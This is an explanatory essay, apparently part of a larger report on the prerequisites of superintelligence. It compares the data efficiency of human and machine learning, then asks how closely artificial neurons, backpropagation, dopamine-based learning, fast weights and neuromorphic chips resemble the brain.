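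For longer projects the 300 years are misleading, because no recording is longer than four months. Together the recordings would show every stage of building a chip plant, but none would show someone making an early decision and dealing with its consequences five years later. A learner would have to link early decisions to later results using documents, people's memories or general understanding, as people often do. Most chief executives learn from a few decades of their own experience and other people's accounts, not from thousands of complete careers. Reed's argument therefore shows that systems which need huge numbers of examples will struggle with such work, but not that every system will.

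Forethought also expects data to slow progress in other ways. Today's models learned about the transformer partly from the large literature on it, and no such literature would exist for a technique that an AI had just invented. Once models exceed the best human experts, developers can no longer improve the data by hiring better experts. Some companies may also refuse to share records that give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought would be surprised if the delays from new techniques and from the loss of expert data more than doubled the time a rapid improvement in AI software takes. This estimate is a judgement, and it assumes that someone finds the efficient algorithm.

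### Human text or informative feedback

Massive datasets of human text are not a strict prerequisite for superintelligence. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in board games without any human text, and human text doesn't contain the answers to questions that people haven't settled. Still, every system with broad abilities has so far started from human writing. For now it is by far the most efficient introduction to most subjects, and without it a developer would need an enormous amount of trial and error.

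Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that independent confirmation that text is true will run short, even though models can produce text forever. They think developers should look for that confirmation in commercial events, such as a payment clearing or a shipment arriving. Both work for Alibaba, which runs marketplaces and would benefit if developers agreed, but the distinction between text and confirmation is still useful.

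Real-world feedback can also be unreliable. In Ding and Wang's example, an agent buys goods in six steps, and at each step there is a 10% chance that the website gives it wrong or outdated information. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, the purchase succeeds only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Training would penalise nearly half of the agent's perfect attempts, so the agent would need many more attempts to learn which of its choices mattered.

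A superintelligence would therefore need enough informative feedback on nearly all the work it has to master. Computers can provide much of that feedback for mathematics, but in medicine, business and government some of it has to come from real-world results, which arrive only as fast as patients recover and companies grow. The amount needed depends on how much a system can learn from each experience, and present systems need far more feedback than people seem to.

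## Whether people learn from far less data

Mordecki roughly estimates that a large language model trains on 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood (about 10¹³ tokens against 10⁸ to 10⁹ words). If people learn that much more from each word, intelligence does not require massive datasets, even though present methods do. The word counts may be misleading, though, because people also learn by seeing, touching and acting, and they start life with a brain that evolution has shaped.

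### What children hear and read

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates upper and lower limits on the number of words people take in, based on research on the speech around children. A child in talkative surroundings hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and roughly 200 million by age twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week may reach 400 million. A child around adults who speak much less hears closer to 100,000 words a month, or six million by age five and about 30 million by twenty.

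Mordecki's range is therefore a little high, and the gap is a little wider than it first appears. A training set of 10¹³ tokens is 25,000 times what the keen reader has encountered by age twenty, and more than 300,000 times what the person exposed to the least language has encountered. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, states that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words, and ten trillion words would take over 800,000 years.

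The most informative comparison is with the children who hear the least language. They can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, while 2023 models trained on as little text produced at best incoherent autocomplete. Frank warns that the tests differ, since researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models complex reasoning problems. Fairer tests might narrow the gap, but he doubts they would close it, because adults pass most of the tests used for models after encountering a tiny fraction of the text that models are trained on.

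### The data that reach the eyes

LeCun thinks word counts miss nearly everything a child learns from. In 2024 he estimated how much visual data reaches a four-year-old:

2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 = about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

At two bytes per token, 10¹³ tokens of text come to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child would have received 57 times as much data as the model.

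An essay on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, corrects two of these inputs. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that each human fibre carries about 10 bits per second, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20%. With both corrections, the total by age four drops to about 8.6 × 10¹³ bytes, four times LeCun's figure for text and about equal to today's largest training sets. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun himself now gives a similar figure, about 10¹⁴ bytes, for both the child's visual input and all the text on the internet.

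The answer depends heavily on where one counts the data between the eye and behaviour. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, says that only about a million bits per second leave the retina and 10,000 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information rate of human behaviour at about ten bits per second. The table applies each rate to LeCun's 16,000 hours.

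| Where the data are counted | Bits per second | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Both optic nerves, LeCun in 2024 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Both optic nerves, corrected | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 8.6 × 10¹³ |
| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 10⁶ | 7.2 × 10¹² |
| Entering the visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10⁴ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Behaviour, Zheng and Meister | 10 | 7.2 × 10⁷ |

Zheng and Meister's figure measures how many different outcomes a person can choose between in a given time. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about ten bits per second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar result, since the cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements and one record holder took in the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster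 Minds?* (2026) explains that only differences that change the outcome of the task count, so striking the same key in a slightly different way adds no information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that other researchers contest the figure of ten bits. Zheng and Meister's own table includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, but a factor of four hardly matters for this purpose.

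By this measure, people do learn from far less data than language models. Someone awake for 16 hours a day absorbs about 4 billion bits in twenty years. At four characters per token and one bit per character, ten trillion tokens contain 40 trillion bits, about 10,000 times as much.

One objection is that people learn a great deal that they can't report. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The edges each kitten saw covered a range of only about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, and part of its visual cortex rewired itself to match. Even perfect knowledge of this change would amount to only log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

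This shows how little information some learning leaves behind, but not how much experience the learning took. The kittens looked at the stripes for a long time to gain those two bits. A language model also keeps only a small part of what it reads. So ten bits per second is better understood as a limit on what people take away from experience than as a measure of the experience itself. Children may rely heavily on the raw visual data to learn about objects, distances and causes.

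People born blind provide a more direct test. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that blind people and deaf people are as generally intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that depend on the missing sense. Older estimates in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* put sight at 10⁷ bits per second, touch at 10⁶ and hearing at 10⁵, so a blind child receives only about a tenth of the usual data. That is still a lot of data, and the child can also move about and try things. But the intelligence of blind people shows that people don't need LeCun's petabyte of video to become intelligent.

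### What the genome can pass on

Perhaps people need less data because evolution did most of the training. The amount that evolution could have passed on is easy to calculate. The human genome has about three billion bases, and each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 / 8 = 750 million bytes.

A network with a trillion one-byte parameters is over 1,300 times larger than the human genome, much of which has nothing to do with the brain. A full list of the brain's connections would be larger still. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 36 bits, so recording where each of 10¹⁴ synapses leads would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 600,000 genomes.

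*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calls this the genomic bottleneck. The genome can't hold a finished wiring diagram of the brain, so the results of evolution have to be compressed into rules for growing one. One rule can shape many neurons. The human retina, for example, has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, so one genetic change to a type can alter the same small circuit in thousands of places.

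Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). A small network, representing the genome, generated the weights of a much larger one. This compressed the weights by orders of magnitude, but even with no training of its own, the larger network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one.

Animals show how much such rules can achieve. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that even the cleverest learning algorithm would not have time to produce it.

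He also describes how inborn abilities and learning can work together, which seems more relevant to people. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is inborn, but each map has to be learned. Face recognition may work similarly. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and then spend years learning whose they are.

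The genome could therefore supply the general layout of the brain, a tendency to notice faces and speech, and the learning algorithm and drives that Byrnes expects evolution to have specified. It couldn't supply English vocabulary, and calculus and programming are too recent for evolution to have encoded them.

This weakens the claim that evolution was our pretraining, if that means people inherit something like a trained model. The inheritance is still important, though. The genome's 750 megabytes is tiny for a set of weights but enormous for an algorithm, since the code that trains a language model may be only a few hundred lines long. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) notes that the data people receive vary greatly, yet nearly everyone develops human-level intelligence. It takes this as a sign that how the brain is built matters more than the amount of data. If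 so, engineers might find an equivalent without repeating evolution, but nobody yet knows which parts of the inheritance are responsible.

### Networks trained on a child's share of data

Researchers can test present methods directly by giving a network about as much language as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. Entrants train a network on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers compare the networks on tests of grammar and language understanding. Many of the grammar questions require the network to pick the correct one of two nearly identical sentences.

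On these tests, the best entries in 2023 outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The winner of the 31 entries in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden from the middle of a text. None of the entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, which is some evidence against the view that text-trained models fall short because they lack images. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher, so in 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the data.

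BabyLM suggests that a network can learn most of English grammar from a childhood's worth of words. Its tests hardly cover reasoning or broad knowledge, so it provides no such evidence for them. A network trained on a child's data also doesn't necessarily develop like a child. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* found that versions of GPT-2 with restricted data and architecture didn't reproduce the way children speak.

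Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a neural network on recordings of one child's experience. The child wore a head camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which produced 61 hours of usable video, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period, with some 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to give similar internal codes to a video frame and the words spoken at the time, and different codes to frames and words that did not occur together. If "ball" was often spoken during frames that contained a ball, the codes for the word and those frames gradually became more similar.

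The team tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures from the child's recordings. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With unfamiliar pictures of isolated objects, the figure fell to about 35%. The experiment shows that a fairly general method can connect words to objects with very little data and no inborn knowledge of language. But the network did not make sentences, ask for things or understand what other people want, all of which a two-year-old can do.

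Another experiment imitates what evolution might contribute. According to the LessWrong essay, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens describing patterns on a grid, each generated by a different hidden rule. The model had to work out the rule to predict the next part of a pattern. When it then trained on ordinary text, it learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from nothing, and it did better than a model first trained on ten times as much web text. Training on something other than language can evidently help a model learn language, but this speedup is still far smaller than a factor of 10,000.

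### Learning from scratch and learning one more thing

Many of the most dramatic comparisons compare an experienced person with a network that starts with random weights. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed roughly 18 years of recorded human games and then, by the LessWrong essay's calculation, 13,300 years of playing against itself to reach the top level of the strategy game StarCraft II. People can become competitive in under a year, but they already know what an army is, that bridges are for crossing and that it's bad to run out of money.

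Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge matters. They disguised a simple video game, for example by replacing the keys, ladders and monsters with plain blocks. When they hid all the main clues about objects at once, people took more than twenty minutes to finish, up from under two. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising the moves. Players still knew that objects persist and how to move around a space, so even this was far from a test of learning from nothing.

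Artificial systems can also learn quickly from scratch in a simple enough world. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. After the equivalent of two hours' play at each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 29% above the human baseline. It beat the baseline in 15 games, mostly ones with fast action and frequent rewards. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to work out what the game is about, it scored 100 points, compared with a human baseline of about 70,000.

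A pretrained language model has prior knowledge too, and it can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example or use new software after reading the manual once. For tasks like these, people and machines may need similar amounts of new data. Patel objects that the gap reappears when developers want a model to learn a lasting skill, which can take examples from hundreds of experts and thousands of attempts at a single problem. A student might do a textbook exercise only once or twice, and someone who has finished school doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

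Both sides are partly right. Prior knowledge lets both people and models learn from a few examples. But models needed far more data to acquire that knowledge, and they still need much more practice than people to turn a few examples into a dependable skill, a process that also involves continual learning.

### Learner drivers and self-driving cars

Driving is a popular example, but most comparisons use the wrong quantities. One writer in Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of the distance Waymo's cars have driven on real roads.

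A sixteen-year-old has also spent about 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles take about 6.7 million hours, so the ratio of Waymo's experience to the teenager's drops to around 70 if childhood counts. Patel puts the ratio at a thousand to ten thousand even with childhood included. Reaching that range requires adding Waymo's billions of simulated miles, or using the ten billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its software.

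None of these totals shows how many miles the systems needed to learn to drive. Waymo's cars drove many of their miles after they could already drive. The computer in the car also limits what the system can learn. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters of four bits each, and a brain has roughly 3,000 times as many synapses. The LessWrong essay suggests that a network's small size may be part of the reason it needs so much driving.

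Byrnes replied to the essay with a fairer version of the challenge, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, then gets 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm would learn to drive that way, because if one could, companies would have used it instead of putting so much work into self-driving cars. The author accepted that some ideas are missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That figure is a guess, and two years of driving is still some 350 times the 30 hours in Byrnes's challenge, so Byrnes has the stronger case on the evidence so far.

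### Many connections and little experience

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, attributes the gap to the different problems that brains and models have to solve. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts two or three billion seconds, which gives roughly 50,000 connections per second of experience. A large language model has perhaps a hundredth as many connections and is trained on around ten tokens of text per connection.

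A brain can use a great many connections to learn as much as possible from each experience, while a language model has to fit an enormous amount of knowledge into relatively few. Hinton suggests that the two may suit different learning rules, and that the method used to train artificial networks may be better than the brain's at fitting a lot of knowledge into few connections. On this view, there is a trade-off between learning efficiently from data, as people do, and having broad knowledge, as the models do.

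Larger networks need less data to reach a given error, which fits the argument, but the scaling formula predicts only a modest reduction. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's size penalty is 0.081 and its data penalty is 0.075. An infinitely large network would have no size penalty, so its data penalty could rise to 0.156 without increasing the total error. Such a network would need about a seventh of Chinchilla's data, or roughly 190 billion tokens, which is still nearly 500 times what the keen reader encounters by age twenty. Patel did a similar calculation with the original constants, found a reduction of about ten times, and concluded that people must be on a different scaling curve.

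The formula describes networks trained in the usual way, so it can't rule out Hinton's explanation. It does show that adding connections while keeping the present learning rule wouldn't be enough. Zador argues that more connections alone might even do harm, because a learner with few examples and many adjustable parameters can fit everything it has seen and still be wrong about the next case. For example, a curve with five free parameters can pass exactly through 2, 4, 6 and 8 and then give 42 as the next value. To avoid this, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need strong inborn constraints, a suitable learning rule or both. No one has trained an artificial network with 10¹⁴ parameters on 10⁸ words using such a rule, so Hinton's explanation of the gap is plausible but still lacks a working example.

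### How much data a more efficient learner would need

People develop their intelligence with a few hundred million words, and some with a few tens of millions, so human-level intelligence does not require trillions. That is enough for a learner with the right starting structure and a world to explore. Nobody has reproduced this result in a machine, so developers who use present methods still need massive data in practice.

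A superintelligence would also have to know much more than any one person. Frank's keen reader gets through about ten million words a year. Ten years of such reading in each of a thousand professions would come to 10¹¹ words, about 1% of a present training set. A superintelligence that learned as efficiently as a person might therefore not need as much text as today's models to gain this breadth of knowledge. But much of what experts know comes from practice, and it would have to learn that from something other than text.

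Developers may never need models to learn that efficiently where data are plentiful. Patel points out that a person who had to read all the public code on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training. A company can afford to train a model that way because it spreads the cost over billions of uses. The human advantage matters most where data are scarce, as in the unrecorded work that Reed describes.

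## How far artificial neurons and their training resemble the brain

People may learn from less data because their neurons can do more than artificial ones, or because their synapses change by a better rule. Either explanation would give engineers something specific to copy. Artificial networks go back to a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated a neuron as an on-off switch. In the 2025 Quanta Magazine article *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, the historian of science Matthew Cobb dismisses their framework as "complete rubbish". He is right that nervous systems are wired differently, but we can't tell from that which of the missing details matter for intelligence.

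### Imitating one cortical neuron

In *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev (2023) describes an experiment he published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021. They trained artificial networks to imitate a single neuron and measured the neuron's complexity by the size of the smallest network that succeeded.

The neuron was a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal cell, a common type in the cortex. The team sent random signals to synapses all over its dendrites for more than 200 hours of simulated time. The artificial network received the same signals and had to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

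The researchers first tested the method on a textbook neuron that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when it crosses a threshold. A network with one hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly. Predicting the pyramidal cell's spikes took a network with seven layers, each 128 units wide, that received the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Given one moment when the cell fired and one when it didn't, this network gave the first a higher chance of a spike 99.1% of the time. The researchers then trained 75 networks of different sizes on the cell and found that they needed five to eight layers to reach about this accuracy.

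Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, one type of molecule that responds to neurotransmitters. They let more current through if other synapses have already raised the voltage nearby, so the effect of a signal depends on where and when other signals arrive. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the team removed these receptors and adjusted the input to keep the cell firing at the same average rate, a single hidden layer was enough.

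The team also modelled a single branch with nine synapses. Signals that arrived in sequence from the tip towards the cell body had a different effect from the same signals in reverse order. A standard artificial neuron adds up inputs that arrive together, so it can't detect their order by itself. *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2015) uses a similar idea in a model neuron whose dendrites detect synapses that are active at the same time.

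Carlsmith's highest estimate of the brain's computation assumes that imitating each neuron takes a deep network like this one. But a neuron that is hard to imitate may not do much useful computation. Similarly, predicting the exact voltage inside a transistor takes complicated physics, but a digital computer uses only whether the transistor is on or off. The number of layers also depends on the accuracy the team required and the kind of network they used.

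Spieler and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, later imitated the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with millions in the original network. That is only a few for each of a pyramidal cell's thousands of synapses. They used memory units whose contents fade at different speeds, which suit a neuron better than a stack of layers does. *Functional Connectome* (2022) extends the imitation method from single neurons to small networks, including a model of circuits in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Imitating a group of neurons together might take fewer parameters than imitating them one by one.

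### Spikes, chemical signals and cell types

Because real neurons communicate in spikes, the timing of incoming signals can affect whether a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires when its charge reaches 1, each incoming signal adds 0.6, and half the charge leaks away every millisecond. Two signals arriving together bring the charge to 1.2, and the neuron fires. If they arrive a millisecond apart, the charge from the first has fallen to 0.3 when the second arrives, so the total reaches only 0.9 and the neuron doesn't fire.

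Neurons can also carry information in how often they fire. Cobb describes a neuron in maggots that fires faster the further the body stretches. His contrast with on-or-off artificial neurons applies to early networks. A modern artificial neuron usually outputs a graded number, which can represent a firing rate quite well but leaves out the exact timing of spikes. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much the cortex relies on that timing.

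Neuromodulators are harder to match in an artificial network. These chemicals spread widely and, for seconds or minutes, change how whole groups of neurons respond. "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network," the neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine. But an artificial network can learn to let one part of its activity multiply another, which can have a similar effect. It may therefore perform the same function without a separate chemical system.

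The brain also has several hundred types of neuron, while most artificial networks use the same simple unit throughout. Identical units can still perform different functions because training gives them different weights. But in preliminary work, Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, found that networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. His team has also proposed that signals modelled on neuromodulators would help with continual learning. He warns that every biological detail requires more computation, so engineers have to find out which ones are worth including.

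### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Geoffrey Hinton told the radio station WBUR (*The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, 2025) that the basic problem in training a network is deciding whether to strengthen or weaken each connection. This is easy for a connection that leads straight to the output, but for one deeper in the network, the answer depends on everything between it and the output. Backpropagation finds the answer by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output.

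A simple example network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The input is 1, and both hidden neurons receive it through a weight of 0.5, so each outputs 0.5. Neuron A connects to the output with a weight of 2 and neuron B with a weight of −1, so the network outputs (2 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.5) = 0.5. If the target is 1, the squared error is 0.25, and it changes at a rate of 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1 as the output rises.

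To get the rate for each incoming weight, backpropagation multiplies this −1 by the neuron's outgoing weight and by the input:

- Neuron A: −1 × 2 × 1 = −2, so its incoming weight should rise
- Neuron B: −1 × (−1) × 1 = 1, so its incoming weight should fall

The rate for both outgoing weights is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the incoming weights become 0.7 and 0.4, and the outgoing ones 2.05 and −0.95. The new output is 1.055, and the squared error drops from 0.25 to 0.003.

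The two hidden neurons behaved identically but needed opposite corrections, because their outgoing weights had opposite signs. A computer can look those weights up. In a brain, they would be the strengths of synapses on another cell. *Somato-dendritic Synaptic Plasticity and Error-backpropagation in Active Dendrites* points out that synapses transmit information in only one direction. The brain would therefore need separate connections to carry errors backwards, and their strengths would have to keep matching the forward ones as learning changed them.

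It would also have to stop the errors from interfering with ordinary signals. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists several proposed solutions, such as using separate neurons for errors, or processing errors in the dendrites and ordinary signals in the cell body.

### Possible substitutes for backpropagation

The backward connections may not have to match the forward ones exactly. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that networks can learn even when errors travel back through fixed random weights. In the example, random weights of 0.5 and −0.3 would give rates of −0.5 and 0.3 instead of −2 and 1, which still move both incoming weights in the right direction. If a random weight has the wrong sign, learning tends to bring the forward weights into rough agreement with the backward ones. But in 2018 Bartunov and colleagues found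 that this method did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

In *Backpropagation and the Brain*, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) suggested that the brain might represent errors as differences in activity. Feedback from higher areas would push each neuron's activity towards a more useful level, and its synapses would change according to how much that activity changed. For example, if feedback raised a neuron's activity from 0.5 to 0.6, the difference of 0.1 would cause its active synapses to strengthen. This wouldn't require any information about weights elsewhere.

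In predictive coding, each layer of the brain predicts the activity of the layer below, and error neurons signal the difference. The network first adjusts its activity to reduce these errors, then changes its synapses to reduce the errors that remain. Each synapse's change depends only on the activity of the two neurons it connects. Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that under some conditions these changes are close to those backpropagation would make.

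Song and colleagues (2024) think the brain's differences from backpropagation may be an advantage. In their theory, prospective configuration, neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon, but one day its ear is injured and it hears nothing. Backpropagation would weaken the connections from the sight of the river, so the bear would also expect less smell next time. Under prospective configuration, this side effect appears while the activity is settling, and the connection to smell strengthens to compensate. In their simulations this reduced interference between old and new learning, but the settling takes many steps on an ordinary computer.

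Dvořák's *Mozek se organizuje sám, vědci proto učí stejnému principu i umělou inteligenci* reports on an even simpler approach from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in October 2026. The network started with random connections and organised itself using local rules, including one that strengthens connections between units that are active together. It learned to classify images about as well as conventionally trained networks. However, nobody has shown that such rules can train anything comparable to a large language model.

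### Looking for error signals in the cortex

If the brain does something like backpropagation, different neurons should receive different error signals. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* describes a direct test in mice. The experimenters connected a few neurons in each mouse's cortex to a picture on a screen, so that activity in some turned the picture towards a target angle and activity in others turned it away. The mice had to learn to raise the first group's activity relative to the second's.

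The experimenters recorded activity in each neuron's cell body and distant dendrites, and measured how far the dendrites' activity was above or below what the cell body's activity predicted. If the brain broadcast one error signal to all neurons, both groups should have reacted in the same way. Instead, the signals in the dendrites depended on whether a neuron's activity helped or hurt. Backpropagation needs this kind of information in the earlier example, because neurons A and B required opposite corrections.

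In *Change detection in the primate auditory cortex*, marmosets, which are small monkeys, listened to a repeated tone and then a different one. When the tone changed, a higher auditory area appeared to send an error signal back to lower areas. The study did not show that the signal altered any synapses. The evidence from the mice is stronger, but it's also compatible with predictive coding and other rules that give each neuron its own error.

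Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, built a model of several cortical areas that carries out backpropagation, with some pyramidal cells representing information and others representing errors. The model suggests that a cortex could use backpropagation, but not that ours does. How the brain learns has limited bearing on what superintelligence would require, because engineers already have a rule that trains very large networks. The brain's rule would be a prerequisite only if no other method could provide some needed ability, such as learning a lasting skill from a few examples.

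### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

The closest match between a machine learning rule and the brain concerns reward. Temporal-difference learning calculates an error at each moment:

error = reward now + value of the next situation − value of the present one

The value of a situation is the reward the learner expects to follow from it. (The full formula also gives distant rewards slightly less weight.) Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. The light's value starts at 0. After each trial, the learner changes it by half the error at the time of the juice.

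| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After many, juice withheld | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The error moves from the juice to the light as the learner comes to expect the juice, and it turns negative when the juice doesn't arrive. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow the same pattern. Before training, unexpected juice made the neurons fire in a burst. After training, they fired at the signal for the juice and hardly reacted to the juice itself. If the juice didn't come, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

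In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested in rats whether dopamine causes learning, which a resemblance in activity alone doesn't prove. A rat that already knows that one cue predicts sugar water normally learns little about a second cue presented alongside it, because the reward doesn't surprise it. When they used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons as the reward arrived, creating an artificial surprise, the rats learned much more about the second cue.

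Machine learning then led to another discovery in neuroscience. AI researchers had found that programs often learn better if they predict a range of possible rewards instead of only the average. Dabney and colleagues (2020) reanalysed recordings from mice and found that some dopamine neurons consistently reflected higher reward predictions than others, so together they could represent such a range.

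The match isn't perfect. Some dopamine neurons respond to movement, and in 2022 Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release better fits a different rule, in which an animal looks back from a reward to find its causes. Dopamine is also mostly a broad signal that things went better or worse than expected. It can't direct one neuron to strengthen a synapse and another to weaken one, so the brain probably needs another mechanism for that. Still, the match is good evidence that evolution and engineers can arrive at a similar solution, and machines already use this one.

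### Fast weights

An artificial network normally changes on two timescales. Its activity changes with every token, and its weights change only during training. Synapses in the brain change on many timescales, and some changes fade within seconds or minutes. Since the 1980s, Hinton has worked on giving networks similar temporary changes, called fast weights, which are added to the ordinary ones and hold short-term memories.

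In a version that he and colleagues published in 2016, the fast weight between two neurons follows the rule

new fast weight = λ × old fast weight + η × activity of the first neuron × activity of the second

Here λ sets how slowly memories fade, and η sets how strongly the network stores new ones. If λ is 0.9, η is 0.5 and both neurons have an activity of 1, the fast weight between them rises from 0 to 0.5. After ten more steps without joint activity, it falls to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.17. Meanwhile, activity in either neuron helps reactivate the other, so the network can recall recent inputs without keeping the neurons active.

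Hinton argues for fast weights largely because they can store more. A thousand neurons have only a thousand levels of activity, but they can have a million connections, which leaves far more room for temporary memories. In a 2024 interview with the entrepreneur Joel Hellermark, he said that networks still lack fast weights and will eventually need them. He blamed the delay on hardware. Chips work efficiently when they use the same weights for many inputs at once, which they can't do if every conversation has its own weights.

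Language models may already have much of what he wants. A transformer stores numbers for each earlier token in its context and uses them to process the next one. In 2021 Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed that a simplified version of this process is mathematically equivalent to fast weights. So language models may mainly lack a way to turn this temporary memory into a lasting one.

### Is the brain really so efficient?

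The main reason often given for copying the brain's hardware is that it runs on 20 watts. Carlsmith's central estimate is that the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about the same number of operations per second but uses up to 700 watts, so by this estimate the brain is 35 times as efficient. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the chip is nearly three times as efficient as the brain, and at the high end the brain is 3,500 times as efficient as the chip.

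Comparing energy per task doesn't require such an estimate. In 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. Many people would need longer than that to write the answer. Phones already run small language models on less than 20 watts, although Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that no neural network could ever run on 20 watts.

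Machines use far more energy than brains during training. On H100 chips running at full speed, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 4 would take 97 gigawatt-hours, as much as nearly 28,000 brains use in twenty years. Real training runs use more because chips don't stay at full speed and need cooling. Leo Kozachkov, a neuroscientist at IBM, asks whether a fair comparison should add hundreds of millions of years of evolution to the brain's total. Either way, high energy use makes intelligence more expensive, but it doesn't prevent an ordinary chip from running the necessary calculations.

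### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some of the brain's physical organisation. They keep memory close to the circuits that use it, and many communicate in spikes, so inactive parts use little power. In The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), Mihai Petrovici, a member of Max's team, explains how this could make both AI and brain simulations run faster and use less power.

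In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, then the largest neuromorphic system, which had 1.15 billion artificial neurons and drew up to 2,600 watts. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons with these machines would take up to about 194,000 watts, nearly 10,000 times as much as a brain uses, so copying some of the brain's features evidently doesn't reproduce all of its efficiency.

Spiking networks are also awkward to train. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Engineers get round this by treating the sudden step as a smooth slope during training. In early results from 2025, Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. It produced text up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on a small conventional chip, using half the energy.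 The model was thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

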